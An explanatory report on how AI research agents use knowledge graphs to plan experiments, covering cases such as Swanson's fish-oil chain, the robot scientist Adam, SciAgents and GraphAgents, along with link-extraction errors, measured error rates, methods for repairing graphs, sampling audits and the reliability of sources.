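# Safety and Reliability of AI Research Agents That Plan Experiments from Knowledge Graphs

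## How research agents use knowledge graphs to plan experiments

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between nodes, which may be genes, enzymes, compounds or materials. Each link represents one fact, such as "compound A inhibits enzyme B". *Bridging data and discovery* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a scientific knowledge graph as a directed, labelled graph G = (V, E), where V is the set of nodes and E the set of links. "Directed" means that the order of the nodes matters ("A inhibits B" is a different fact from "B inhibits A"), and "labelled" means that every link has a named relation, such as "inhibits".

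Researchers have long used knowledge graphs to look up facts and predict missing ones. More recently, they have connected these graphs to AI agents that plan research. A large language model (LLM) has learned from text to read, write and call software tools. An agent is an LLM that pursues a goal over several steps. A research agent searches the graph for a connection nobody has tested, states it as a hypothesis (a testable claim), and drafts an experiment.

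Software, now often another LLM, builds most of the graph by turning sentences in published papers into links, a process called extraction. A false link can lead a laboratory to run a useless experiment. An experiment can also injure someone even if the hypothesis behind it is sound.

### From a question to an experiment

Suppose a hospital laboratory wants to keep a bacterium from growing as a slimy film on catheter tubing. Its graph contains these six links, all of them invented for illustration:

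| Link | Where the link came from |
|---|---|
| Orbic acid *inhibits* enzyme E | Paper 1, purified enzyme in a test tube |
| Enzyme E *produces* signal S | Paper 2, living bacteria |
| Signal S *triggers* film formation | Paper 3, living bacteria on glass |
| Film formation *blocks* catheter tubing | Paper 4, hospital records |
| Orbic acid *occurs in* oak bark | Paper 5, chemical analysis |
| Orbic acid *releases chlorine gas with* bleach | Supplier's safety sheet |

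The right-hand column gives each link's provenance, which is the paper, sentence, dataset or experiment it came from. The graph also needs an ontology, an agreed vocabulary that defines its nodes and relations. Without one, "biofilm" in Paper 3 and "slime layer" in Paper 4 might become separate, unconnected nodes. Using one term for different relations is just as easy a mistake. If "inhibits" covers both slowing an enzyme down and making a cell produce less of it, the graph will connect facts that have little to do with each other.

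The graph connects orbic acid to film formation only indirectly, through a path, which is a chain of links called hops. This path has three hops: orbic acid inhibits enzyme E, enzyme E produces signal S, and signal S triggers film formation. An agent that finds the path can reason that the acid should reduce enzyme activity, which should reduce the signal and therefore the film. The resulting hypothesis is that orbic acid reduces film on catheter tubing.

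To test this, the agent proposes growing the bacterium on pieces of tubing with several doses of the acid and weighing the film after two days. The plan includes two comparisons, untreated tubing and a negative control. The negative control is a similar acid that does not affect enzyme E, so it should not thin the film if the hypothesis is right. If both acids thin the film equally, acidity is a better explanation than the enzyme.

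The path doesn't show two problems. Paper 1 used purified enzyme, so the acid may never get inside a living cell. The sixth link is off the path, so a search from orbic acid to film formation need not include it, but a technician who disinfects the used tubing with bleach would breathe in the chlorine.

### Swanson's chains and the robot scientist Adam

Reasoning of this kind is much older than LLMs. In 1986 Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist with no medical training, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers constrict. He combined findings from two sets of papers. A few papers had reported thick blood and stiff red blood cells in Raynaud patients. Others, which did not mention Raynaud's in their titles, had reported that dietary fish oil made blood thinner and red cells more flexible, as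 *EpiphaNet* recounts.

If one body of research links A to B, another links B to C, and nobody has published on A and C together, then a link between A and C is worth testing. Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, describes the procedure for another of Swanson's cases, magnesium (A) and migraine (C). The researcher searches the titles in MEDLINE, a medical literature database, for each subject and lists the terms that the two sets of titles share. An expert then filters the list, and the remaining B terms suggest how a lack of magnesium might be linked to migraine. In the "open" form of the method, the researcher starts with only the disease and looks for an A. In the "closed" form, the researcher already suspects a pair and looks for B terms that connect it.

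Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College tested the fish oil idea in a double-blind trial, reported in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They randomly assigned 32 patients to fish oil or an olive oil placebo and concluded that the supplements "may improve tolerance to cold exposure and delay the onset of vasospasm". Swanson cited the result as support for his approach. It does support the approach, but it comes from one small trial of one chain and doesn't show how many equally plausible chains would have failed. The later literature doesn't help much with that question because, as Bekhuis notes, developers of newer systems mostly evaluated them by checking whether they could rediscover Swanson's early findings.

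Two literatures can share a word simply because both belong to medicine. Swanson and his collaborator Neil Smalheiser therefore designed their program ARROWSMITH to ignore several thousand common words and let the user restrict the B terms to a category such as dietary factors. Chains that pass these filters still need to be tested experimentally.

Adam, a robot scientist at Aberystwyth University in Wales, added the experiment. Its makers, Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, gave it a logical model of yeast metabolism, which did much the same job as a knowledge graph. Adam looked for enzymes that yeast must have but for which biologists had not found the gene. The planning went as follows:

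1. Find an enzyme in the model with no gene assigned to it.
2. Collect the genes that encode the same enzyme in other organisms.
3. Search the yeast genome for similar sequences. Each match is a hypothesis: this yeast gene encodes that enzyme.
4. Work out from the model which nutrients should change the growth of a yeast strain that lacks the gene.
5. Grow that strain and normal yeast, each with and without the nutrient, and compare the growth curves.

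The robot could start up to 1,000 such experiments in a day. The design allowed the results to update the model, which would then generate new hypotheses. This is called a closed loop because the results of one experiment determine the next.

Adam formed 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of them by experiment. Sparkes and colleagues then verified three of the 12 by hand and found support in the literature for six more. Adam may have been wrong about the gene YIL033C. It predicted that the gene encodes the enzyme glutaminase, and its tests with 11 nutrients agreed with the prediction. But the gene encodes part of a protein that regulates metabolism, which could produce the same growth pattern. Adam never considered this explanation because its model did not represent that kind of regulation. The experiment was well run, but it did not establish the reason for the growth pattern.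 There is some evidence that the gene does both jobs.

### What graphs do in present systems

Research agents now use knowledge graphs as a store of facts, constraints and results, as a map of software tools, and as a source of ideas.

A knowledge graph can store what a laboratory knows and has done. *Genesis-DB* (Reder, Gower and colleagues, 2023) describes a database for a yeast laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, which holds growing conditions, hypotheses, protocols and results under a single ontology. Other designs try to store more of the argument behind each fact. Ding and colleagues point out that a bare link such as "drug inhibits protein" leaves out the dose, the timing and the place in the body. *Large Knowledge Model* (2026) addresses this by breaking each paper into claims, their premises, the experimental conditions under which they hold, and the weak points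 of the argument, each with references back to the source. In the invented example, such a record would attach "purified enzyme in a test tube" to the first link, so that an agent could take it into account.

In a knowledge graph of tools, the nodes are programs instead of facts about nature. SciToolAgent, one of the systems Ding and colleagues survey, uses such a graph to choose programs and run them in a workable order for tasks such as designing proteins or predicting how chemicals react. A mistake in this graph produces a wrong calculation, even if the agent's scientific facts are all correct.

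The third use, as a source of ideas, comes directly from Swanson's method. The agent receives part of the graph and writes a hypothesis from it. In the biomedical system *BioDisco* (2025), one agent selects five to ten relevant nodes, and a second reads the surrounding part of the graph and typically writes three hypotheses, each a single testable sentence of no more than 30 words. Two systems from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) produce whole research proposals.

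### SciAgents

*SciAgents* (Ghafarollahi and Buehler, 2024) describes a system built for materials that imitate biology. The system's graph comes from about 1,000 papers, according to MIT's *Need a research hypothesis?* (2024). It contains over 33,000 nodes and almost 49,000 links, according to *Paper-club sessions: SciAgents* (2025), a summary by a reading group at the company CloudWalk.

The process starts with two concepts, which a user picks or the software draws at random. The software then samples a path between them. It can take the shortest path, but a random one wanders through more concepts on the way and gives the agents more material to work with. It also gives them more links, any of which might be false. The path and its surroundings form a subgraph, which passes through a series of LLM agents:

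- The Ontologist defines the concepts in the subgraph and explains how they relate.
- Scientist 1 writes a proposal with seven parts: hypothesis, expected outcome, mechanisms, design principles, unexpected properties, comparison with existing materials, and novelty.
- Scientist 2 expands the proposal and suggests particular simulations and experiments.
- The Critic reviews the result and recommends improvements.

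Ghafarollahi and Buehler made two versions. One runs the agents in a fixed order. In the other, the exchange between agents changes as it proceeds, a Planner lays out the work, and an Assistant checks whether the idea is new.

The main example started with the concepts "silk" and "energy-intensive". Scientist 1 proposed combining silk with dandelion pigments. CloudWalk reports a predicted strength of up to 1.5 gigapascals, compared with 0.5 to 1.0 for ordinary silk, with about 30 percent less energy used in processing. The Critic raised doubts about large-scale production, long-term stability and the environmental effects of the solvents, and recommended pilot studies. The finished document was 8,100 words long.

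All of those figures are predictions, and none is backed by laboratory measurements. Buehler told MIT that laboratory work should come last, after the system has selected its best ideas, because it is slow and expensive. This is a reasonable way to save money, but it means that every step before the laboratory, including the Critic, consists of language models assessing text. An 8,100-word proposal can look much more certain than the few links it started from.

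### GraphAgents

Stewart, Hage and colleagues (2026), in *GraphAgents*, applied a similar approach to replacing PFAS, a family of persistent fluorine-based chemicals, in medical tubing. They built two graphs. One covers PFAS in depth and has 144,380 nodes and 458,643 links from the full text of 4,716 articles. The other covers material properties in general and has 315,020 nodes and 773,541 links from 63,222 abstracts. An LLM extracted the links, and software merged nodes whose names were close enough in meaning. Each link in the PFAS graph has a tag identifying the passage it came from.

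Five agents then work in sequence. The Planner breaks the user's question into smaller ones, such as what temperatures PFAS tubing withstands. Hybrid GraphWeave answers them from the PFAS literature, using the five closest passages and the links that came from them. The Evaluator reduces the answers to a list of requirements, such as a tensile strength of 20–30 megapascals and thermal stability at 250–400°C. Creative GraphWeave finds the nodes in the larger graph that best match these requirements and searches for paths between those nodes. Finally, the Engineer proposes a material, justifies it, lists its expected properties and likely difficulties, and names the paths it relied on.

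The fourth step loses a lot of information. "Thermal stability in range 250–400°C" became the node "temperature stability", with no numbers. A long requirement about surviving sterilisation and repeated temperature changes became "Biological durability". The software also ignored the direction of links when searching. One path connected temperature stability to biological durability through perovskite solar cells, even though the graph recorded that the solar cells lack temperature stability. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge the loose matches and regard some of them as a possible source of unexpected ideas. They also found uninformative links such as "friction coefficient changes to friction coefficient".

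The proposed material depended heavily on the search method. With the shortest paths, the Engineer proposed a plastic called polylactic acid with cellulose fibres and a thin coating. With the five shortest paths for each pair of nodes, it proposed polyurethane with cellulose crystals and alumina. A search that followed each branch up to five nodes deep led to natural polymers with carbon nanotubes. When the researchers required every path to pass through silk, the proposed material was made of silk. The procedure could not determine which of these materials, if any, would work as tubing.

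Stewart and colleagues evaluated the system by removing agents step by step and having another LLM, GPT-5, score the outputs blind on six criteria, none of which measured whether the material would work. The full system scored 42 points out of 60 and the Engineer alone scored 18, but criteria such as "task decomposition" and "source attribution" reward a system for having the components that the full version has. On novelty, the two tied at 7. A version without the path search, which kept the Planner and the retrieval from the PFAS literature, scored 40. So most of the measured gain came from dividing up the question and retrieving literature, and the search for new connections added little.

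The researchers made none of the four materials for the study and state that experimental validation is still necessary. *MARS*, a follow-up by Hage, Hsu and colleagues in the same group, adds a stage that assesses whether a laboratory could manufacture the candidate and sends it back for revision if not. The group did not make a physical sample of the three-layer film that this system proposed, either.

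### Reliability and safety

A proposal is reliable if its claim is likely to be true and its experiment would be informative, and safe if acting on it is unlikely to do harm. A proposal can have either property without the other, though people tend to confuse the two because careless work is often both wrong and dangerous.

The first GraphAgents proposal is unreliable but mostly harmless, since a laboratory that made the tubing would waste some time and plastic. Two of the links that the Engineer received concern heat treatment. One connects it to improved biological durability, and the other to reduced mechanical properties. The Engineer cited the first link but contradicted the second by writing that the treatment would maintain mechanical properties. It also gave the material a melting point of 180°C, although the requirements called for stability at 250–400°C.

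A correct connection between two separate literatures can also be dangerous. Bekhuis lists viruses as weapons among the subjects to which Swanson applied his method, and a correct connection on that subject could help somebody do harm. This is the problem of dual use, in which the same knowledge can serve both good and bad ends. Better extraction and better reasoning would make such a result more dangerous. A correct hypothesis can also lead to harm on a smaller scale, through an accident. Orbic acid might prevent film on catheters, but even in a well-designed experiment the bleach would still release chlorine.

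Fact-checking therefore cannot replace a check for hazards. Ding and colleagues likewise propose separate layers for physical feasibility, for safety and ethics, and for expert review of high-stakes decisions, though this is a research direction rather than a tested system. They also warn that errors may compound when an agent works in a loop, because a mistaken result can enter the graph and become the starting point for later plans.

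A plan on its way from the graph to the bench should therefore pass these checks, in this order:

1. **Link.** Compare "orbic acid inhibits enzyme E" with the sentence in Paper 1 that it came from.
2. **Source.** Find out whether Paper 1 itself deserves belief, and whether anyone has repeated or retracted its result.
3. **Reasoning.** Decide whether three true links really add up to the hypothesis, given that the acid may not enter a living cell.
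4. **Experimental design.** Make sure that the doses, controls and measurements could show the hypothesis to be wrong.
5. **Hazard.** Screen the whole procedure for danger to people, equipment or the public, including the cleaning up.
6. **Expert sign-off.** A qualified person approves the plan, or it does not run.
7. **Run and record.** Carry out the plan that the expert approved and store the result with its provenance, even if the acid did nothing.
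8. **Trial of the whole system.** Before relying on the agent for real work, run it from start to finish on cases with known answers and deliberate faults.

The hazard check in step 5 comes after the design because the danger depends on the exact quantities and steps, which the design specifies. Any later change to the plan therefore requires another check. For example, if the expert at step 6 asks for a different disinfectant, the new version has to go through step 5 again.

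## Checking that each link matches its source

The first check compares each link with the passage it came from. A link passes if it accurately records what the researchers wrote. Links from retracted or fabricated papers can also pass, so the source needs a separate check.

### How a sentence becomes a link

In the catheter example, Paper 1 might contain the sentence "Orbic acid inhibited purified enzyme E at 200 micromolar". Extraction software turns this into a link in four steps:

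1. It finds the entities, which are the words that name things ("orbic acid" and "enzyme E").
2. It matches each entity to an identifier, a code in a standard catalogue, so that different names for one thing lead to the same node.
3. It chooses the relation and its direction (orbic acid *inhibits* enzyme E).
4. It stores the source, which means at least the number of the paper and preferably the sentence itself.

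*MedKGent* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for about 10 million abstracts from PubMed, a large index of biomedical papers. A separate tool recognises genes, diseases, chemicals and three other kinds of entity and assigns the identifiers. "ANP" and "NPPA", for example, are both names for gene 4878. An LLM then chooses among 12 relations for the pairs of entities. The software runs the same request 50 times and uses the share of runs that produce a link as that link's confidence score. It discards links that score below 0.6 and stores the rest with the abstract's number and date.

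This score measures how often the model gives the same answer, so a mistake gets a perfect score if the model misreads a sentence the same way 50 times out of 50.

### What goes wrong

These invented examples show five ways in which a link can misrepresent its source:

| Error | Sentence in the paper | Link in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity | "Orbic acid esters inhibited enzyme E." | Orbic acid *inhibits* enzyme E |
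| Reversed direction | "Signal S is produced by enzyme E." | Signal S *produces* enzyme E |
| Lost negation | "Orbic acid did not inhibit enzyme F." | Orbic acid *inhibits* enzyme F |
| Guess stored as a finding | "Orbic acid may inhibit enzyme E." | Orbic acid *inhibits* enzyme E |
| Lost context | "At a near-lethal dose, orbic acid inhibited enzyme E in mouse liver cells." | Orbic acid *inhibits* enzyme E |

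All five have turned up in real graphs. The graph that *MEDAKA* (Sengupta, Selby and colleagues, 2025) built from drug leaflets listed iron as an ingredient of the painkiller OxyNorm, although the leaflet named iron oxide. Entities were also the largest source of errors for SemRep, a rule-based extraction program from the US National Library of Medicine. *Broad-coverage biomedical relation extraction with SemRep* (Kilicoglu, Rosemblat and colleagues, 2020) traced 26.9% of its errors to finding entities and matching them to identifiers.

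*GraphMERT* (Belova, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports a reversed link in a graph built by an LLM. The graph listed stroke as the cause of a paradoxical embolism (a clot that crosses from the veins to the arteries), when the clot causes the stroke. *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a graph of Chinese diabetes guidelines, lists links in the wrong direction among the known errors of LLM extraction. One reversed link can ruin an experiment, because the agent will try to change a cause by acting on its effect.

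In patient records, verbs often express negation. In *Clinical Knowledge Graph Construction and Evaluation with Multi-LLMs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), Das, Atmakuri and colleagues used handwritten rules to turn "denies chills" into a record that chills were absent. The rules had to allow for the misspelling "deneid". *KGCQual* (2026) cites research in which extraction programs without a fixed relation list mishandled negation in up to 40% of cases. That figure is the worst case for one type of program and may not apply to LLMs.

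*A Knowledge Graph of Combined Drug Therapies Using Semantic Predications* (Du and Li, 2020) gives an example of a guess stored as a finding. The researchers in a cancer trial had concluded that a combination of three drugs was "feasible in patients with advanced solid tumors". SemRep turned this into the link "capecitabine *treats* advanced malignant solid neoplasm", and made similar links for the other two drugs. Calling a treatment feasible means that doctors can give it to patients, which is a much weaker claim than that it shrinks tumours, and the researchers had claimed nothing about capecitabine alone. SemRep marks such links as inferred, but if the graph drops the mark, the inference looks like a trial result.

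Context is the easiest thing to lose because a bare link leaves it out, so a single case can become a general rule. *SemaTyP* (Sang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which SemRep extracted the link "hemofiltration *treats* digoxin overdose" from a report of one patient with an overdose of the heart drug digoxin. Sometimes the source text itself lacks the context. Zhang and colleagues used only abstracts, and they acknowledge that details such as the dose may appear only in the full paper.

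Software also misses links, often because the facts are spread over several sentences. *Large Language Model–Enhanced Drug Repositioning Knowledge Extraction via Long Chain-of-Thought* (2025) attributes 8 of the 13 errors in extracted links to this cause. *Enhancing biomedical relation extraction with directionality* (2025) attributes about 74% of errors on pairs of chemicals and diseases to it.

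### Measured error rates

Extraction is measured by precision, the share of extracted links that are correct, and recall, the share of links in the text that the software extracted. In an evaluation that Sang and colleagues cite, the extraction program SemRep had a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.55, so about a quarter of the links it extracted were wrong and it missed almost half of the links in the text. Kilicoglu and colleagues later measured a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.42 on a collection annotated by hand, even with lenient scoring. On a standard test set of chemicals that cause diseases, SemRep had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.24.

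Errors also enter after extraction. Du and Li combined SemRep's links into groups of drugs that doctors give together, and two curators checked the groups against the trial conclusions. The curators accepted 255 of the 325 groups. Du and Li attributed 25 of the 70 rejected groups to SemRep's errors and the other 45 to their own method of combining links.

SemRep has been retired, but its links still circulate. The National Library of Medicine published them as a database called SemMedDB, which it stopped maintaining at the end of 2024, according to its *SemMedDB download* page. The *SemMedDB Minimal Reference Ingest Guide (RIG)* from the NCATS Translator, a US government project that joins biomedical databases, still lists these links as suitable for hypothesis generation. A laboratory that imports a public graph should check whether SemMedDB is one of the graph's sources.

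Most builders now use LLMs. Xie, Fang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs build inconsistent knowledge graphs from one immune-checkpoint corpus*, gave four of them the same 9,978 abstracts about cancer immunotherapy. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Graphs*, examined links from an agent that researches questions on the web and builds a graph as it goes. Their results and those of three projects already mentioned vary widely:

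| Graph | Text | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEDAKA (Sengupta and colleagues) | Irish drug leaflets | People | 3,427 of 3,549 links correct (96.6%) |
| MedKGent (Zhang and colleagues) | PubMed abstracts | Two experts | Over 86% of 2,767 links correct or "likely correct" |
| Four LLMs (Xie and colleagues) | Immunotherapy abstracts | Two experts | 138 of 151 links correct (91.4%) |
| Web agent (Shi and colleagues) | Web pages | Not stated | 2.4% of 6,014 links anomalous |
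| Qwen3-32B, an LLM (Belova and colleagues) | Diabetes papers | Qwen3-32B | 40.2% of links supported |
| GraphMERT (Belova and colleagues) | Diabetes papers | Qwen3-32B | 69.8% of links supported |

Of the 122 leaflet links that were not fully correct, 88 were incomplete and 34 were wrong. Sengupta and colleagues also read ten leaflets in full to look for missing links and estimated recall at 87.2%. Most of the anomalies in the web agent's graph were mild. In 1.48% of all links, the passage was relevant to the relation but did not state it. Another 0.65% had no basis in the passage, and 0.27% had a distorted meaning or direction.

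The low figures come from a study that set out to show the weakness of LLMs. Belova and colleagues trained GraphMERT, a very small language model, on diabetes papers and a set of trusted medical links, from which it learned how to use each relation. They compared it with Qwen3-32B, a general LLM about 400 times larger. The LLM tended to reinterpret the relations to fit its own background knowledge. In the study's medical vocabulary, a "finding site" is a part of the body, but the LLM took "site" to mean any location and produced "diabetes *has finding site* urban area". It linked obesity to diabetes by seven relations, including "part of" and "has component", when only "associated with" was valid. It also produced "diabetes *has method* mammography" because both words appeared in one abstract. Adding examples to the prompt did not reliably prevent these errors.

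Belova and colleagues conclude that people should avoid LLM-generated graphs in high-stakes fields such as medicine, but their results don't quite support that. A graph built by a larger LLM, Grok 4 Fast, scored 79.4% with the same judge, well above GraphMERT, though it scored below GraphMERT when Gemini 2.0 Flash was the judge. The study does show that a mid-sized LLM can do badly with a technical list of relations, and that the builder may not notice without checking.

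### Why the figures differ so much

Drug leaflets are among the easiest texts to process because they follow a standard format and a regulator has reviewed them. The drug is always the first node in a MEDAKA link, so links are unlikely to be reversed, and some of the nine relations are as simple as "has colour" and "has shape". A result of 96.6% is unlikely on research papers, where authors hedge, make comparisons and refer back to earlier sentences.

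The relation list matters as much as the text. The most common relation in MedKGent is "Associate", which is true of many pairs that appear together in an abstract. "Negative correlate" is a more definite claim, and the two LLMs that Zhang and colleagues used as judges accepted slightly fewer of those links. *BioTriplex*, a collection of full-text papers published in 2026, has 21 relations between genes and diseases. Its makers gave the models the entities, so the models only had to choose the relation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the LLMs prompted with five examples, still reached an F1 score (a single number that combines precision and recall) of only 0.54. A smaller model trained on the collection reached 0.63.

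Judges also use different criteria for a valid link. Zhang and colleagues counted "likely correct" as valid. The judge in the GraphMERT study had to reject links that added nothing medically meaningful, so some true but trivial links probably failed. Changing the judge from Qwen3-32B to Gemini 2.0 Flash raised GraphMERT's score from 69.8% to 79.7% on the same graph.

The evidence is mixed on whether LLM judges err in a predictable direction. Xie and colleagues had an LLM judge 51 links that experts had also scored. It rejected 18 of the 48 links that the experts considered correct and accepted none of the wrong ones, though there were only three. For the drug leaflets, the LLM judge and the human reviewers counted almost the same number of links as correct (3,439 and 3,427), but they may not have agreed on which ones. The judge accepted one link on the grounds that "somnolence is a common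 side effect", which is a reason to think the link is true in general but doesn't show that it was in the leaflet.

Human judgment needs just as much care. When two experts first scored the links for Xie and colleagues, they agreed on only 55%. After they rescored the links using written rules, agreement rose to 92%, and it was 94% on another 100 links that neither had seen when the rules were written. For *Enhancing Knowledge Entity Relation Extraction in Abstracts and Full-text Content* (2026), an annotator reviewed the cases where a model had disagreed with the reference answers and found that some of the reference answers were wrong.

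Many of these figures come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and newer models probably misread fewer sentences. They still can't recover a dose that the abstract leaves out. None of the published rates can replace a measurement on a laboratory's own graph.

### Ways to repair a graph

The usual starting point is a fixed list of relations, each with one meaning. Software can then reject impossible combinations, such as a finding site that isn't part of the body, but it will still accept a false link that fits the list. Experts have to write the definitions, and facts that don't fit the list are lost or recorded under the nearest relation. Putting the list in the prompt isn't enough to enforce it. Xie and colleagues gave all four LLMs the same eight permitted types of entity, and between 16% and 43% of each model's links contained other types.

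MedKGent keeps only one relation for each pair of nodes and uses an LLM to choose between conflicting ones. This simplifies the graph, but if a drug relieves a symptom at one dose and causes it at another, the graph would record only one of those effects. Sang and colleagues instead kept all the relations, each with the ID numbers of the abstracts it came from. In their graph, three different relations join the hormone hydrocortisone to slow-wave sleep, and a reader can look up the four abstracts to see why.

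Storing the supporting sentence takes some disk space and, for full papers, may require the publisher's permission. This doesn't correct any errors by itself, but it makes every other check faster because a reviewer can read the sentence in a few seconds instead of searching the paper. The sentences before and after it should also be stored, since they often name the species or explain what a word like "it" refers to. Separate fields for species, dose and cell type help an agent detect when two links come from different conditions.

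Some builders rely on repetition. Sang and colleagues removed every link that SemRep had extracted only once, which reduced 39.1 million extractions to 17.7 million. That is a high price for an agent looking for new ideas, because a recent discovery may have only one paper behind it. Zhang and colleagues keep single links and raise the confidence score when another abstract yields the same one. If the old score is *s* and the new one is *s′*, the combined score is

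1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *s′*)

Scores of 0.7 and 0.9 combine to give 0.97. This would be the correct probability if the two readings were independent, meaning that an error in one did not make an error in the other more likely. But Belova and colleagues found that the same malformed links recurred across different passages. Three repetitions of one misreading, each scored 0.6, would combine to give 0.94.

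A second model can check the links that the first one extracts. Stephen and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, extracted links from a textbook with one LLM and showed each link to two others from different developers. They kept a link only if both answered yes, which left 6,157 links and removed 1,843. The check takes only two extra requests per link, but the counts don't show how many of the removed links were right or how many of the remaining ones are wrong. A judge as strict as the one Xie and colleagues tested would throw away more than a third of the good links. Models can also share a misconception, and then both will approve it. The prompt should include the passage and ask only whether the passage supports the link, because a model that answers from general knowledge will approve true statements that aren't in the paper.

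A poor graph can still contain many unsupported links after an LLM has been used to filter out invalid ones. When Belova and colleagues removed the links that an LLM judged invalid, the Qwen3-32B graph shrank from 515,460 links to 221,632, and the share of supported links rose from 40.2% to 55.6%.

Keeping only the links that several models extract independently is stricter still, but the results are disappointing. Any two of the four graphs that Xie and colleagues built shared only 6% to 11% of their combined links. Requiring all four models to agree reduced 95,981 links to 1,086. Reference databases contained 42.3% of the remaining links that the researchers could look up, compared with 37.7% for the best single model, a difference that could be due to chance. Since experts had found about nine in ten of the sampled links correct, most of the disagreement seems to come from models picking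 out different true facts, so a link's absence from another model's graph is weak evidence that the link is wrong.

Human review is still the standard against which the other methods are judged, but it is slow. MedKGent contains 2,971,384 links. At one minute each, checking them would take about 49,500 hours, or more than 25 years of full-time work. *TripleGrader* (2026) describes software that lets reviewers grade a link on a scale, for example from 0 to 10, discuss it and revise it. Unlike a yes or no, a grade can show that a link is partly correct, as when it names iron instead of iron oxide. Reviewers can still miss errors, and a specialist in one field may not notice when a link from another field omits a condition stated in its source.

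Hu and colleagues keep doubtful links and label them. They give each link a score that combines how well it fits the permitted relations with how strong its evidence is, and the score stays attached to the link in later searches. In a test on a new version of the guidelines and with a different extraction model, a correct link outscored a wrong one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is good enough for deciding what to read first, but too weak for approving a link for an experiment.

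### Auditing a sample

Since nobody can read the whole graph, a laboratory has to estimate its error rate from a sample. Let *p* be the share of wrong links. One randomly chosen link is correct with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* of them are all correct with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose the audit finds no errors. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

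(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

With 50 clean links, the error rate could still be as high as 6%. In a graph the size of the one behind SciAgents, which has almost 49,000 links, that would mean nearly 3,000 false links. An audit needs 300 clean links to lower the bound to 1%. If the audit finds one error, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, or roughly 9% for a sample of 50. The rule also assumes the auditors notice every error. If they notice only 80% of errors, the bound for a clean sample of 50 is 7.5%.

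In *Text-Attributed Knowledge Graph Enrichment with Large Language Models for Medical Concept Representation*, Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues (2026) audited 50 links, five from each of the ten most common relations in a graph of diagnoses, drugs and procedures. Two clinicians gave the links an average score of 4.84 out of 5. An LLM had inferred the links from hospital statistics, so there was no source sentence to compare them with, and the clinicians judged whether they were medically correct. Even if all 50 were perfect, the average error rate across the ten relations could be 6%. The audit shows very little about any one relation, because five links without errors are compatible with an error rate of 45% (from the exact formula, since 3/*n* is too rough for such a small sample).

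It was still sensible to sample by relation. Suppose a graph has these 10,000 links:

| Relation | Number of links | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Associated with | 9,000 | 1% |
| Produces | 900 | 5% |
| Inhibits | 100 | 40% |

The overall error rate is only 1.75%, but the errors can be concentrated in a rare relation such as "inhibits". A random sample of 50 links has a 60% chance of containing no "inhibits" links, yet an agent planning how to stop a film from forming will depend on them. Accuracy in real systems can vary this much between relations. The test set for *Enhancing biomedical relation extraction with directionality* had 172 pairs of drugs that doctors use together. The model missed about 48% of these links and gave another 49% the wrong relation, leaving almost none correct. Its training data contained only 55 examples of this relation.

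The auditor should therefore draw a separate sample for each relation that matters. If 60 sampled links for one relation contain no errors, the upper bound on its error rate falls to 5%. Doing this for 12 relations would take 720 links, or about 12 hours of reading at a minute each. The auditor can then estimate the error rate of the whole graph by multiplying each relation's error rate by its share of the links and adding up the results. Without this weighting, rare relations would count for too much.

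The links an agent uses in its plans need a separate sample, because they may be wrong more often than the rest. An agent looks for unexpected connections, and a false link between unrelated subjects is one. For example, the false link "Diabetes *has method* mammography" creates a short path from breast imaging to everything in the graph that concerns diabetes. If 2% of all links are wrong, and wrong links are five times as likely to end up in a plan, about 9% of the links in plans will be wrong. The more of these links a path contains, the more likely it is to include a wrong one. Shi and colleagues report that only seven links, or 0.12% of the total, were both anomalous and used in a search before the system corrected them. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't give the share of *used* links that were wrong, which a user of the plans would want to know.

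Heavily connected nodes also deserve extra attention. In the merged graph that Xie and colleagues built, the protein PD-L1 had 2,644 links, while 49% of the nodes had just one. If the software confuses such a protein with another, the mistake can enter thousands of paths.

An audit that starts from the graph can't find missing links, so someone has to start from the text. For *An evidence-weighted knowledge framework with path-aware reasoning for personalized lifestyle management* (2026), three experts marked 619 links in 200 abstracts to compare with an LLM's output. Recall can matter for safety as well as for ideas. If the software had missed the link between orbic acid, bleach and chlorine gas, the technician would still be in danger even if every link in the graph were correct.

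Two auditors should score each sample separately, using written rules that an expert in the subject has approved. The rules have to settle questions such as whether "may inhibit" counts as "inhibits", and whether a link based on a result in mice must mention mice. The auditors should record the number and type of errors, because errors of the same type often have a single cause, such as an ambiguous abbreviation or a badly defined relation. After fixing the cause, the builder should extract the links again and draw a new sample, since the repair was based on errors found in the old one.

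Sampling is for judging the graph as a whole. Before a particular plan goes further, somebody should read the source passage for every link it relies on, which means three passages for orbic acid.

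## Checking that the source itself can be trusted

The passage behind a link shows what the researchers wrote, but they may have made an honest mistake, or the paper may be fake. Other laboratories may have found the opposite, or the journal may have since retracted the paper. A reviewer can look up a retraction in seconds, but an honest mistake usually goes unnoticed until somebody repeats the experiment.

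### Results that other laboratories can't repeat

Drug companies use knowledge graphs to look for new treatments, so the reliability of early cancer research matters to them. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites an attempt to reproduce 53 landmark studies in preclinical oncology, the laboratory work that precedes trials in patients. The attempt succeeded for only 11 of them. A failure doesn't prove that the original result was wrong, since a small difference in cells or reagents can change the outcome. The 53 studies were also prominent ones, not a random sample. A later reproduction project in cancer biology had mixed results.

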